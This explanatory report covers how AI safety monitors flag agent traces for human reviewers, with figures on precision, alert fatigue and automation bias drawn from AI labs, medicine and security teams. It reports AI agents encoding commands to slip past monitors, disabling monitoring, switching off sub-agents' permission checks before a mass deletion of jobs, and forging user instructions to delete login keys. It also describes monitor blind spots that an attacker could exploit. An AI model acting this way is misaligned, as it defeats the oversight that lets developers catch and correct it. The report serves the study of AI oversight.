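# What a safety monitor should show a human reviewer when it raises an alarm

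## How an alarm reaches a reviewer, and how the review can fail

A safety monitor is a program that reads what an AI system wrote or did and flags whatever looks harmful. The monitor is often a language model itself, like the system it watches. Usually a person then reviews the flagged case and decides whether there is a real problem. Somebody has to design what that person sees, which could be a one-line warning, a number, a paragraph of reasons, or a raw record that would take an afternoon to read. Hospitals have faced this design problem for decades with drug-interaction warnings, and computer security teams have faced it with intrusion alarms. AI companies came to it later, when they began running AI agents on their own systems.

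An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through tasks with many steps and little help. AI developers increasingly rely on agents for internal work, including safety research and training new models. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, describes the companies' concern that a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, could use its access to this work to sabotage the research that might expose it.

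### A deleted log

Suppose an engineer tells an agent to delete logs older than 30 days. The agent does so, but it also deletes an audit log that is two days old. An audit log records who did what on a system, and investigators use it to reconstruct events. A monitor reads the session and flags it as "deletion of audit logs, suspicion 87 of 100".

The *trace* is the step-by-step record of what the agent saw, wrote and did. In this episode, it contains the engineer's request, the list of files, and each command with its result. The *alert* is what a person sees when the monitor flags a case, which here is a single line. The *reviewer* is the person who decides whether the flagged case is a real problem, perhaps a researcher on the company's safety team. The *verdict* is the monitor's stated conclusion, here "Deletion of audit logs"; a less specific monitor might output only "harmful".

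The 87 is a *suspicion score*, a number for how likely or how serious the problem is. Scales vary. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* describes tests of monitors that score traces from 1 to 10. The tests separately measure how far the scores fall from reference scores and whether they put the traces in the right order. A monitor can order traces correctly even when its scores are far from the reference scores. In that case, a reviewer could infer from an 87 that the trace looks worse than most, but not that the chance of harm is 87%.

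An *explanation* gives the monitor's reasons, either as text ("the file was newer than the 30-day limit") or as highlighting on the suspicious lines. *Evidence* is original material that the reviewer can check without trusting the monitor, such as the deletion command and the date on the file.

The one-line alert is accurate, but it leaves out nearly everything the reviewer needs to know. The agent may have used a file pattern that was too broad, thought it was being helpful, or removed a record of its own earlier actions. The monitor would give the same verdict in all three cases, and quite possibly the same score.

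### From the trace to the reviewer

In the usual process, as GovAI describes it, monitors read transcripts of agents' actions and flag suspicious activity. Human reviewers then examine the flagged activity, judge whether it is concerning, and choose a response. Most of this happens offline, after the agent has acted. A reviewer alerted to the deleted audit log can restore it from a backup or stop the next deletion, but the alert comes too late to prevent this one.

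OpenAI announced in March 2026 that its monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Over five months the system processed tens of millions of traces, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, fewer than one in ten thousand. The monitor at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's strongest models. The behavior it caught included agents encoding commands to get them past monitors and agents trying to upload files to the public internet. Higher-severity cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

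A researcher from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, and another from the safety group Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI in July and August 2026 looking for weaknesses in its monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that they found several new vulnerabilities and that METR estimated coverage at roughly 75% to 94% of internal agentic traffic. This estimate doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's coverage figure, which was for coding traffic in March, because METR's was for agent traffic more broadly and OpenAI was expanding the system at the time. OpenAI has since told METR that it patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

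When OpenAI announced its monitoring system, it listed what the monitor receives but not what the human reviewer sees. According to the announcement, the monitor receives everything the agent saw and did, including its tool calls and its chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts.

Anthropic has published more about the middle of the pipeline, most fully in the April 2026 alignment risk update for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Two monitors ran side by side. One read only the agent's output, including its chain of thought, and covered all such output from the most common agent programs. The other also read the prompts, meaning the agent's input. It covered every case the first monitor had flagged, and otherwise only samples of traffic: 25% of the consequential tool calls from those common programs, 0.2% of other traffic that showed signs of tool use, and a very small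 share of everything else.

In a case like the deleted log, a monitor that reads only output can't see the engineer's instruction unless the agent happens to repeat it. It can report that an audit log disappeared, but it can't reliably report that nobody asked for the deletion.

A second stage then filtered out common kinds of false alarm, discarding 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts. A tool summarized the remaining flags in layers, and a researcher received about 30 summaries a week from that monitor. Across the whole pipeline, researchers read roughly 50 traces a week by hand and escalated them as needed.

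In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put first-stage flags at about 10,000 a week, from a monitor that ran on at least a tenth of code edits and commands for most employees. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts, or one transcript for every 500 flags. By August the company had moved the prompt-reading monitor to a newer model, and the manual queue still stood at about 50 traces a week, according to a security blogger's commentary on the company's report (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts work out at about 45 a week. The similarity is partly coincidence, because OpenAI counted alerts and Anthropic counted traces that somebody read. Both figures are small enough for a few people to handle, but both companies also have an enormous volume of traffic that no person looks at.

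An Anthropic reviewer starts from a model-written summary and can then read the trace. Anthropic does not say whether the reviewer also sees a score. Its staff examined a number of the monitors' chains of thought and believe that they are reasonably faithful and that the monitors disclose what they notice. Neither company has said whether reviewers see the monitor's reasoning, or in what form.

If the reviewer reads the case and dismisses it, the case ends there. At Anthropic, a reviewer who thinks it is serious reports it on the company's internal Slack, and staff decide how much effort to put into an investigation. They are more likely to assign a team to a major problem than to a rare failure with no clear path to serious harm. They may then undo the damage, look for similar actions elsewhere, patch the monitor or change how the company trains its models. Anthropic has not measured how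 well these investigations work.

Some newer monitors act before a human reviews the alarm. After several security incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a classifier for its test environments that looks for models trying to break out. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The reviewer then has a different question to answer, because the harm may not have happened and a false alarm interrupts a job.

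### Cases that no person sees

Four rates describe how well the automatic part of the pipeline works. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 traces and 10 of them are truly harmful. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are harmful, is 1%. If the monitor flags 8 of the 10, its *recall* is 80%. If it also flags 99 of the 990 harmless traces, its *false-positive rate* is 10%. The reviewer gets 107 alerts, of which 8 are real, so the *precision* is about 7%. Reviewers experience precision most directly because it is the share of their alerts that are real, and it can be very low even for a good monitor when harm is rare.

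Companies can measure recall only on attacks they already know about, so they write test attacks. The monitor Anthropic described in February caught 91% of 187 synthetic traces containing subtle attacks. To estimate false positives, Anthropic measures how often a monitor flags ordinary internal traffic, nearly all of which is presumably harmless. In April, the prompt-reading monitor flagged 1% of this traffic.

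Even when the first stage has good recall, a case may not reach a reviewer. To test the second stage, Anthropic mixed five transcripts from an internal attack exercise into one day's traffic, and the pipeline surfaced four, though the sample is tiny. The company also adjusts its filters regularly without remeasuring what they miss. GovAI has criticized both companies for publishing too little for outsiders to judge the whole path.

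In two real incidents, Mythos Preview mass-deleted jobs on a computing cluster, apparently by accident. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage favored actions that could lead to a catastrophe and these deletions did not seem to be that serious. Anthropic says it would have wanted to see them. An alarm about the deleted audit log could easily fail to reach a reviewer for the same reason.

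Other attacks never reach a reviewer because the monitor misses them. During METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic, a METR staff member found an attack strategy that the prompt-reading monitor caught close to 0% of the time. A long transcript can also hide an attack. On one hard benchmark, the monitor caught 87% of attacks, but only 32% when testers put 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of harmless transcript before the attack and another 200,000 after it. Anthropic considers the longer test less like its real setup, where the monitor runs many times over the course of one transcript.

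Some traffic has no monitor at all. According to the commentary, the August report describes an agent that an employee set to work on a sensitive cluster, outside both logging and offline monitoring. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. Agents may also disable the monitor themselves. Rao's *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (2026) reports that this happened at OpenAI.

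No alert design can help with any of these. But they limit how much a reviewer's good judgment can achieve, and they are relevant to one of the two ways that judgment goes wrong.

### How the reviewer goes wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. The term comes from aviation research of the 1990s. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots used automated aids in simulated cockpits. They distinguished errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out.

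In the deleted log example, suppose the agent made an innocent mistake with a file pattern. The reviewer makes a commission error if she sees "suspicion 87" and reports sabotage without opening the command. An omission error is easier to overlook. Suppose that ten steps later the same agent gave itself permission to write to a protected folder, and the monitor missed it. The reviewer makes an omission error if she checks only the audit log the alert flagged, is satisfied about the deletion, and closes the case without noticing the permission change, even though she had the trace open.

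An organization can commit the omission error on a larger scale if its staff take few or no alarms in the queue as a sign that the agents are behaving. The unmonitored cluster is not an example of an omission error, since nobody there relied on the absence of alarms from a monitor.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. The Act describes this bias as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the system's output. The EU postponed the requirement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 where the AI is part of a product that other EU safety law already covers.

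To measure the harm automation bias does, researchers need something they can count. *Over-reliance* means that a person does worse with the monitor's help than without it on cases where the monitor is wrong. If reviewers who read only the trace correctly dismiss the file-pattern mistake, and reviewers who also see the 87 escalate it, the second group over-relied. The comparison is essential because a reviewer who would get the case wrong either way has made a mistake that the monitor did not cause.

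Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake, *under-reliance*, which means rejecting or ignoring the monitor when it is right. Anthropic trains models partly in practice environments, where a model attempts tasks and earns rewards, and it uses automated monitors to look for environments where a model could cheat. It found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company doesn't say how often this happened, but it reports that by the spring of 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to settle each flag. It has responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working on the monitors' precision. Better precision would help if reviewers were dismissing flags too quickly partly because the monitors raised too many false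 alarms.

*Alert fatigue* is the decline in attention after many alerts that were false or unimportant. Anthropic suspects it among its own engineers. Its coding agent usually asks the user to approve any command that isn't on an approved list, and this check appears to be weak even against simple attempts to make a bad command look relevant to the task. Anthropic thinks this is probably because almost none of the requests turn out to be malicious, so users stop being careful. It inferred this from users' behavior rather than from an experiment, and the users were busy programmers, not trained reviewers. People have long complained of the same pattern in the *security operations center*, or SOC, the team that watches an organization's computers and judges security alerts. An analyst who has closed forty harmless "unusual login" alerts since the morning may only glance at the next one.

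All of these definitions assume that somebody knows the right answer, but with real alerts, often nobody does. In one trace that OpenAI described, an automated script repeatedly asked a model for the time. The model eventually answered with text presented as instructions from the user, including an order to delete the folder that holds the user's login keys. OpenAI interpreted this more as extreme confusion than as a serious attempt at manipulation. At least one outside reader thought the model was angry and wanted the prompts to stop, and more detail in the alert would not have settled which interpretation was right.

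A *seeded case* is a case with a known answer that somebody places in the review queue to measure or train reviewers. A manager might slip in a copy of the deleted-log trace in which the agent plainly states that it wants to hide its earlier commands, and see who dismisses it. Anthropic's five planted transcripts were similar, but they tested whether the pipeline would deliver the case to a reviewer, not what the reviewer would do with it.

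### What the alert could show

The alert's designer can choose from roughly the following material for the deleted log. *Context* here means facts outside the flagged action that a reviewer needs to interpret it.

| Part of the alert | In the deleted-log case |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "Deletion of audit logs" |
| Suspicion score | 87 of 100 |
| Explanation | The monitor's reasons, such as that the file was only two days old and the instruction covered logs older than 30 days |
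| Evidence | The deletion command, the date on the file, and the engineer's instruction in the original words |
| Context | What the audit log recorded, whether a backup exists, and whether the agent had permission to touch that folder |
| Full trace | Every step from the engineer's request to the agent's last command |

The first two rows take a second to read, but the reviewer has to take them on trust. The last row could take an hour to read but requires no trust in the monitor. If the alert shows everything, a reviewer with fifty traces to get through in a week will not read it all, and the designer has left to chance which part she reads first. The designer also chooses the order. The alert could show all six items at once, or it could open with the command and the instruction and hold back the 87 until the reviewer has written down what she thinks happened.

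## Choosing which alarms to send to a person

The company decides which flagged cases become alerts before anyone decides how to lay them out. That first decision determines how many of the reviewer's alerts are real and how long she can spend on each one. A clear layout helps her with the cases she receives, but it can't help with cases that a filter discarded, and it may not help much if she has already seen 200 false alarms that week.

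### One harmful trace in ten thousand

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000,000 traces, of which 100 are harmful, and the company must choose between two monitors. Monitor A catches most of the harmful traces but raises many false alarms. Monitor B has a stricter standard for raising an alarm.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.01% |
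| Real alerts | 90 | 60 |
| False alerts | 9,999 | about 100 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 37.5% |
| Review time at ten minutes per alert | about 1,680 hours | about 27 hours |
| Real alerts that reviewers recognize (assumed) | 50% | 90% |
| Harmful traces found | 45 | 54 |

With a false-positive rate of 1%, Monitor A flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless traces. One person would need 42 forty-hour weeks to read all its alerts.

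The result in the last row depends on the assumption above it, that tired reviewers recognize half of Monitor A's real alerts and rested reviewers recognize 90% of Monitor B's. The two monitors would tie if A's reviewers recognized 60%. A company that could pay for enough rested reviewers to recognize 90% of A's real alerts would find 81 harmful traces, and should choose A. A company with only 27 hours for review, and A's alerts in no particular order, would get through about 160 alerts and find one or two real cases.

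The odds that an alert is real equal the odds that a trace is harmful (here 1 to 9,999) multiplied by the ratio of the monitor's recall to its false-positive rate. That ratio is 90 for Monitor A and 6,000 for Monitor B. For half of all alerts to be real, the ratio would have to be 9,999, so even a monitor that caught every harmful trace would need a false-positive rate of about one in ten thousand.

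The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, calling it the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisited it and found that detectors had improved little. Most machine-learning systems still had false-positive rates of around one in a hundred, and only a few reached one in a thousand. Real queues can be worse than Monitor A's. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the alerts at a working security operations center. Only about 0.01% of its daily alerts were linked to a true attack, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey of the field by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026).

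A second filter can improve on both monitors. Anthropic's second stage discarded 95% of flags and kept four of five planted attacks. A filter that performed the same way on Monitor A's flags would leave about 500 false alerts and 72 real ones. Reviewers would need 95 hours to read them, and about 13% would be real. They would then have to recognize only three quarters of the real alerts to match Monitor B. However, the estimate of 72 relies on a detection rate from a test with only five transcripts.

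### When an alert is worth a reviewer's time

OpenAI published a rule for this decision in December 2025, for a model that reviews code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that reads proposed code changes and comments on possible bugs. They wanted it to show a finding only when the expected benefit was greater than the expected cost. In slightly shortened notation, the value of showing a finding is:

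p × C_saved − C_verify − (1 − p) × C_false

Here p is the probability that the finding is correct. C_saved is the cost that catching the problem avoids, C_verify is the cost of a person's check, and C_false is the further damage from a false alarm, such as an unnecessary fix or lost trust. A person has to check every finding, right or wrong, so C_verify appears in full. Setting the expression to zero and collecting the terms in p gives the break-even precision:

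p = (C_verify + C_false) / (C_saved + C_false)

Suppose checking an alarm takes ten minutes, and a false alarm also does harm equal to another five minutes of work. For a bug that would take ten hours to repair later, the break-even precision is 15/605, or about 2.5%. For a minor flaw that would take twelve minutes, it is 15/17, or about 88%. An alarm that saves less time than it takes to check is not worth showing, even if it is certain to be correct.

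With the same figures, the average alert at Monitor A's precision is worth reviewing only if the company would lose at least 28 hours to a real case. For Monitor B, the threshold is 35 minutes. The rule works better when applied to each alert separately, because one of A's alerts may have a 20% chance of being real and the next almost none. But before using a suspicion score as p, a designer has to check how often alerts with that score turn out to be real.

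C_saved and C_false are harder to set for a safety monitor than for a code reviewer. If C_saved is the harm from sabotaged safety research, it may be so large that nearly every alert is worth sending. The company would then have far more alerts worth reading than its reviewers have time for, and it would have to rank them. The saving also depends on the reviewer recognizing the problem. If she recognizes only half of the real cases, the expected saving halves, and the break-even precision for the ten-hour bug rises from 2.5% to 4.9%. C_false should also include the effect of a false alarm on her attention to the next alert, which is hard to measure in minutes.

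OpenAI accepted slightly lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass tools that are slow or noisy. But GPT-5 both caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole code repository and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. OpenAI instead favored catching as many mistakes as possible in the checks it uses during training, because a false alarm there doesn't take up a developer's time.

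In deployment, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate is useful but doesn't measure precision, because an author can ignore a correct comment or make an unnecessary change. The rate was 46% for code changes written entirely by OpenAI's own coding agent and 53% for those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, which would be an omission error as described in the previous section.

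The case for putting precision first is weaker for a safety monitor than for code review. A programmer usually wants bugs found, and a missed bug may still turn up in testing. An agent that meant to sabotage its work would try to hide the problem from every check.

### What many alerts do to the people who read them

Hospital software warns clinicians when two prescribed drugs may interact, and clinicians override most of these warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an override rate of 79.8%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated a rate of 90% and found that it stayed high even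 after adjustments that had significantly reduced the number of alerts.

A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue, because a doctor who knows about an interaction and plans to monitor the patient is right to override the warning. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate varied too widely, from 3.2% to over 90%, to conclude much about doctors in general. Only five of the 44 studies examined what happened to patients.

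Researchers have not agreed on how to tell whether alert fatigue is present. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. They propose measuring a significant and sustained fall in *appropriate* responses from a known baseline. They also suggest comparing types of alert. Fatigue should make people override all types at similarly high rates, so if doctors wrongly override mainly one type, the more likely cause is misjudgment or poor alert design. In that case, cutting the number of alerts would do little good and could hide real dangers.

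*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), an older study, came closer to separating the possible causes. It analyzed records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, covering more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. If clinicians were overloaded, they should accept fewer reminders when they received more of them, or more uninformative ones. If they were becoming desensitized, they should accept a new reminder often at first and less often later.

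The results favored the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. The likelihood of acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, meaning reminders that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. The number of patients and visits made no measurable difference, and six newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over time. These are correlations, and clinicians who received more reminders may have received less useful ones. Accepting a reminder is also not always the correct decision. Still, about a quarter of the reminders were repeats, so removing them seems like an easy change to try. A safety monitor produces the same kind of repeat when it flags the same harmless cleanup script every night.

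In a small study, *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) asked volunteers at a US university, many of them students, to play junior security analysts. Each judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The researchers analyzed results from 51 people.

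The group whose alarms were 86% false took about 40% longer than the group whose alarms were 50% false. Its median precision, the share of a person's escalations that were correct, was 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the other group. Nearly all of this drop is due to the 86% group having more false alarms to get wrong (43 instead of 25), so it is not good evidence that false alarms spoil judgment. The group averages imply that people in the 86% group wrongly escalated about 23% of the false alarms they saw, and people in the 50% group about 28%. Someone with the 50% group's skill would have had a precision of about 0.31 on the 86% group's alarms. Both groups classified about three quarters of all alarms correctly.

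The difference in time, 21.4 seconds per alarm against 15.6, is harder to dismiss. But Layman and Roden did not compare times on true and false alarms, and false ones may take longer to judge. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of true alarms they caught. In an earlier phishing experiment, people missed more attacks, but only when real attacks were about one case in a hundred. Nobody in Layman and Roden's study worked for more than an hour, so it can't show what happens after weeks in the same queue.

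In *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, practitioners who handle alarms confirmed that false-positive rates are high, but attributed most false positives to "benign triggers". A benign trigger is an alarm that correctly matches its rule but reports something the organization has decided to tolerate, such as an outdated program on a machine it can't upgrade.

In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) found that false positives did little harm in some security operations centers, where gaps in what the tools covered were a more serious complaint. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) contrasts this finding with later research in which the bigger concern was vague detection rules and the unnecessary work they make for analysts. Both could be true of different workplaces. If an analyst can close a false alarm in ten seconds, C_verify is tiny and low precision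 is acceptable. Safety reviewers reading long agent traces probably can't close false alarms that quickly.

### Programmers who approve everything

Approval requests from coding agents create a similar burden. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. Nearly half believed they read the requests carefully, and 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The paper also cites a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among users of Anthropic's Claude Code, though a careful user might approve just as many if almost all of the requests were harmless.

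In a smaller study (*Options, Not Clicks*, 2026), Li, Khabra and colleagues asked 16 people about their habits before an experiment. Only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used the "Always Allow" button just to make prompts go away. As in the larger survey, these answers are self-reported.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) documents actual damage through 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Problems with user review were a factor in 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to decide. One prompt asked permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The reports show how approval fails but not how often, because people rarely post about prompts that worked.

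None of these studies tracks the same reviewers from fresh to exhausted and counts their errors. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. If the decline starts after 25 reviews, reliability falls to 50% by the fiftieth.

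Turan ran this model on 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately difficult. With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 64% let 42% of the dangerous ones through, the best result at that capacity. In a second simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the system escalated most routine actions, and never when it escalated about a quarter of them.

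Turan says that the advantage of sending fewer actions follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and knew of no measured curve for people who review agents' actions. The 50% and 90% in the example of Monitors A and B are also assumptions. Researchers have found that people accept fewer reminders when they get more of them, and take longer to work through a queue with more false alarms. These findings make Turan's curve plausible but don't give its slope, so a company can't yet calculate how many alerts a day are too many for its reviewers.

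### Ways to send fewer alerts

If the company doesn't shorten the queue, its reviewers will find their own ways to do it. According to Ndichu and colleagues, overloaded security analysts suppress whole categories of alert, skim by severity, and rely too much on the tool's severity scores. These habits leave blind spots that a capable attacker can exploit. A designed filter also has blind spots, but people can document and test them.

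The simplest remedy is a higher threshold. If the company sends reviewers only traces that score above 90, the deleted audit log from the previous section, at 87, goes unread. A higher threshold tends to miss harmful actions that look ordinary, and an agent that knew roughly what the monitor looks for could try to stay below it. It also does little about benign triggers, because the monitor may be certain, and correct, that an agent deleted a log even when the deletion was harmless. Teams often handle benign triggers by writing exceptions, such as "ignore deletions by the nightly cleanup script". *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An old exception could let through a deletion that has nothing to do with the script.

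**Grouping** combines similar alerts so that one decision covers all of them, which reduces the repeats that Ancker and colleagues found. The risk is that a reviewer closes a group of forty nightly deletions without noticing that it also contains the deletion of an audit log. This risk depends largely on how the designer decides which alerts are similar. "Always Allow" in effect groups all future requests by tool name, so a user who chooses it to let an agent read source code may also have let it read passwords.

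Li and colleagues compared "Always Allow" with a system that asks the user to approve a narrower range of actions, such as reading files in one folder. They replayed 50 real sessions containing 291 actions that, by their labels, went beyond what the user had approved. "Always Allow" stopped none of them, while the narrower permissions flagged 278. In the experiment with 16 people, the narrower system handled 41.9% of the agent's tool calls without asking, because an earlier approval covered them.

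A group can also be a whole session. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area, so that the user reviews one list of changes instead of approving commands one at a time. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. This doesn't work for actions that nobody can reverse, such as reading a secret key, so the user must still approve those beforehand.

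**Risk-based alerting** gives each alert a risk score and notifies an analyst only when the total for one user or machine passes a limit. Security teams have used it since about 2018, mostly with Splunk's software. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but together on one computer in one day they could mean that malware is sending data out. With AI agents, the method could connect the deleted audit log with the agent's decision ten steps later to give itself access to a protected folder, if the monitor gave both at least a low score.

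Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, carried out the first systematic test of the method. They used it to rank alerts so that analysts could start at the top and stop when they ran out of time. An alert ranked higher if its rule had high severity, if many alerts or many different kinds of alert occurred close together on the same machine, if its type was rare, or if it did not recur at regular intervals.

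The main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Across eight datasets, the combined method averaged 0.92, against 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. This is a large improvement, but when real events are rare, many false alerts can still rank above a real one. At 0.92, the average real alert would have about 800 of Monitor A's 9,999 false alerts above it, which would take roughly 130 hours to read. Ranking by severity alone would put about 2,800 above it.

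The test involved no human analysts and assumed that every alert takes the same time to review. Companies that use risk-based alerting have reported gains, including one where the share of alerts that were real rose from about 7% to 33%, but these are anecdotes from adopters. The method is likely to miss harm done in one quiet action, since there is nothing to add up, and harm that an attacker spreads over many accounts or agents so that no total gets high. A high total also needs explaining, because an analyst who learns only that a machine is risky still has to go through the alerts behind the number. This is partly why Uetz and colleagues chose to score individual alerts rather than users or machines.

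With **severity tiers**, a monitor interrupts a person for the worst cases and leaves the rest in a queue or a log. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for higher-severity cases is one example. Hospitals have tried tiers for years, and *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* finds that they proved feasible in single-site studies, which is a modest result for such a common remedy. The system can put a case in the wrong tier before anyone has looked at it, as happened with the two mass deletions that Anthropic's second stage dropped.

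Opening discarded cases at random is a poor way to find such mistakes. Monitor B misses 40 harmful traces among the almost one million it doesn't flag. A reviewer who opened 1,000 unflagged traces at random would have about a 4% chance of seeing a harmful one. She would probably learn more from cases just below the threshold, or from seeded cases written to resemble the harm the filter is most likely to discard.

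## Showing a verdict, a score or a confidence level

An alert that gets through the filters usually opens with the monitor's conclusion. In the deleted-log case, the reviewer reads "deletion of audit logs, suspicion 87 of 100" before she sees any commands. This saves her time if the verdict is right, but if it is wrong she has to notice and overrule it, and in experiments with doctors many participants failed to do this.

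### How a verdict changes what a reviewer looks for

A conclusion shown first can act as an *anchor*, a starting point that later judgments stay close to. It can also change which facts a person looks for. A reviewer who has just read "sabotage" may search the trace for signs of concealment and skim past the line where the agent misread a file pattern. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) suggests both mechanisms to explain why physicians followed bad advice about chest X-rays, but the study didn't record where the physicians looked.

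*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) used an eye tracker to record where twelve radiologists looked as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. The radiologists read them with and without software that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100. With the software, they looked at the cancerous region for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. They also became better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. The probability that they rated a random cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy case rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Searching less of the breast is efficient when the software points to the right place.

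AI support is less helpful when the AI has missed something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked 10 readers from the UK's breast screening program to read 60 cases unaided, then again with AI support six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI support, a measure of the omission error. The researchers deliberately included many AI mistakes, so we can infer little from the drop about how often this happens in a clinic.

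People can also anchor on whichever suggestion comes first. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), participants saw an AI's two most likely answers to each question. They tended to settle on the first and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

### Doctors who followed wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on wrong verdicts. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for breast findings, which helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

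| Average experience with mammograms | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| About 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the system's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got over half of the cases wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the system a median rating of nine out of ten for accuracy and their own skill two out of ten, so following its suggestions may have seemed sensible to them.

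The last two columns describe different mammograms, and nobody read any of them unaided, so these figures are not a before-and-after comparison. Some of the 12 may have been hard enough that the radiologists would have got them wrong anyway, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap was due to over-reliance. The interface also included a heat map, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), so the category was not the only influence. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, that no patient's care depended on the answers, and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

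An error rate of 30% would be low for a safety monitor, though. Even the stricter Monitor B in the earlier example was wrong in 62.5% of its alerts. Its reviewers would probably learn to trust it less than the radiologists trusted a system that had just been right ten times in a row.

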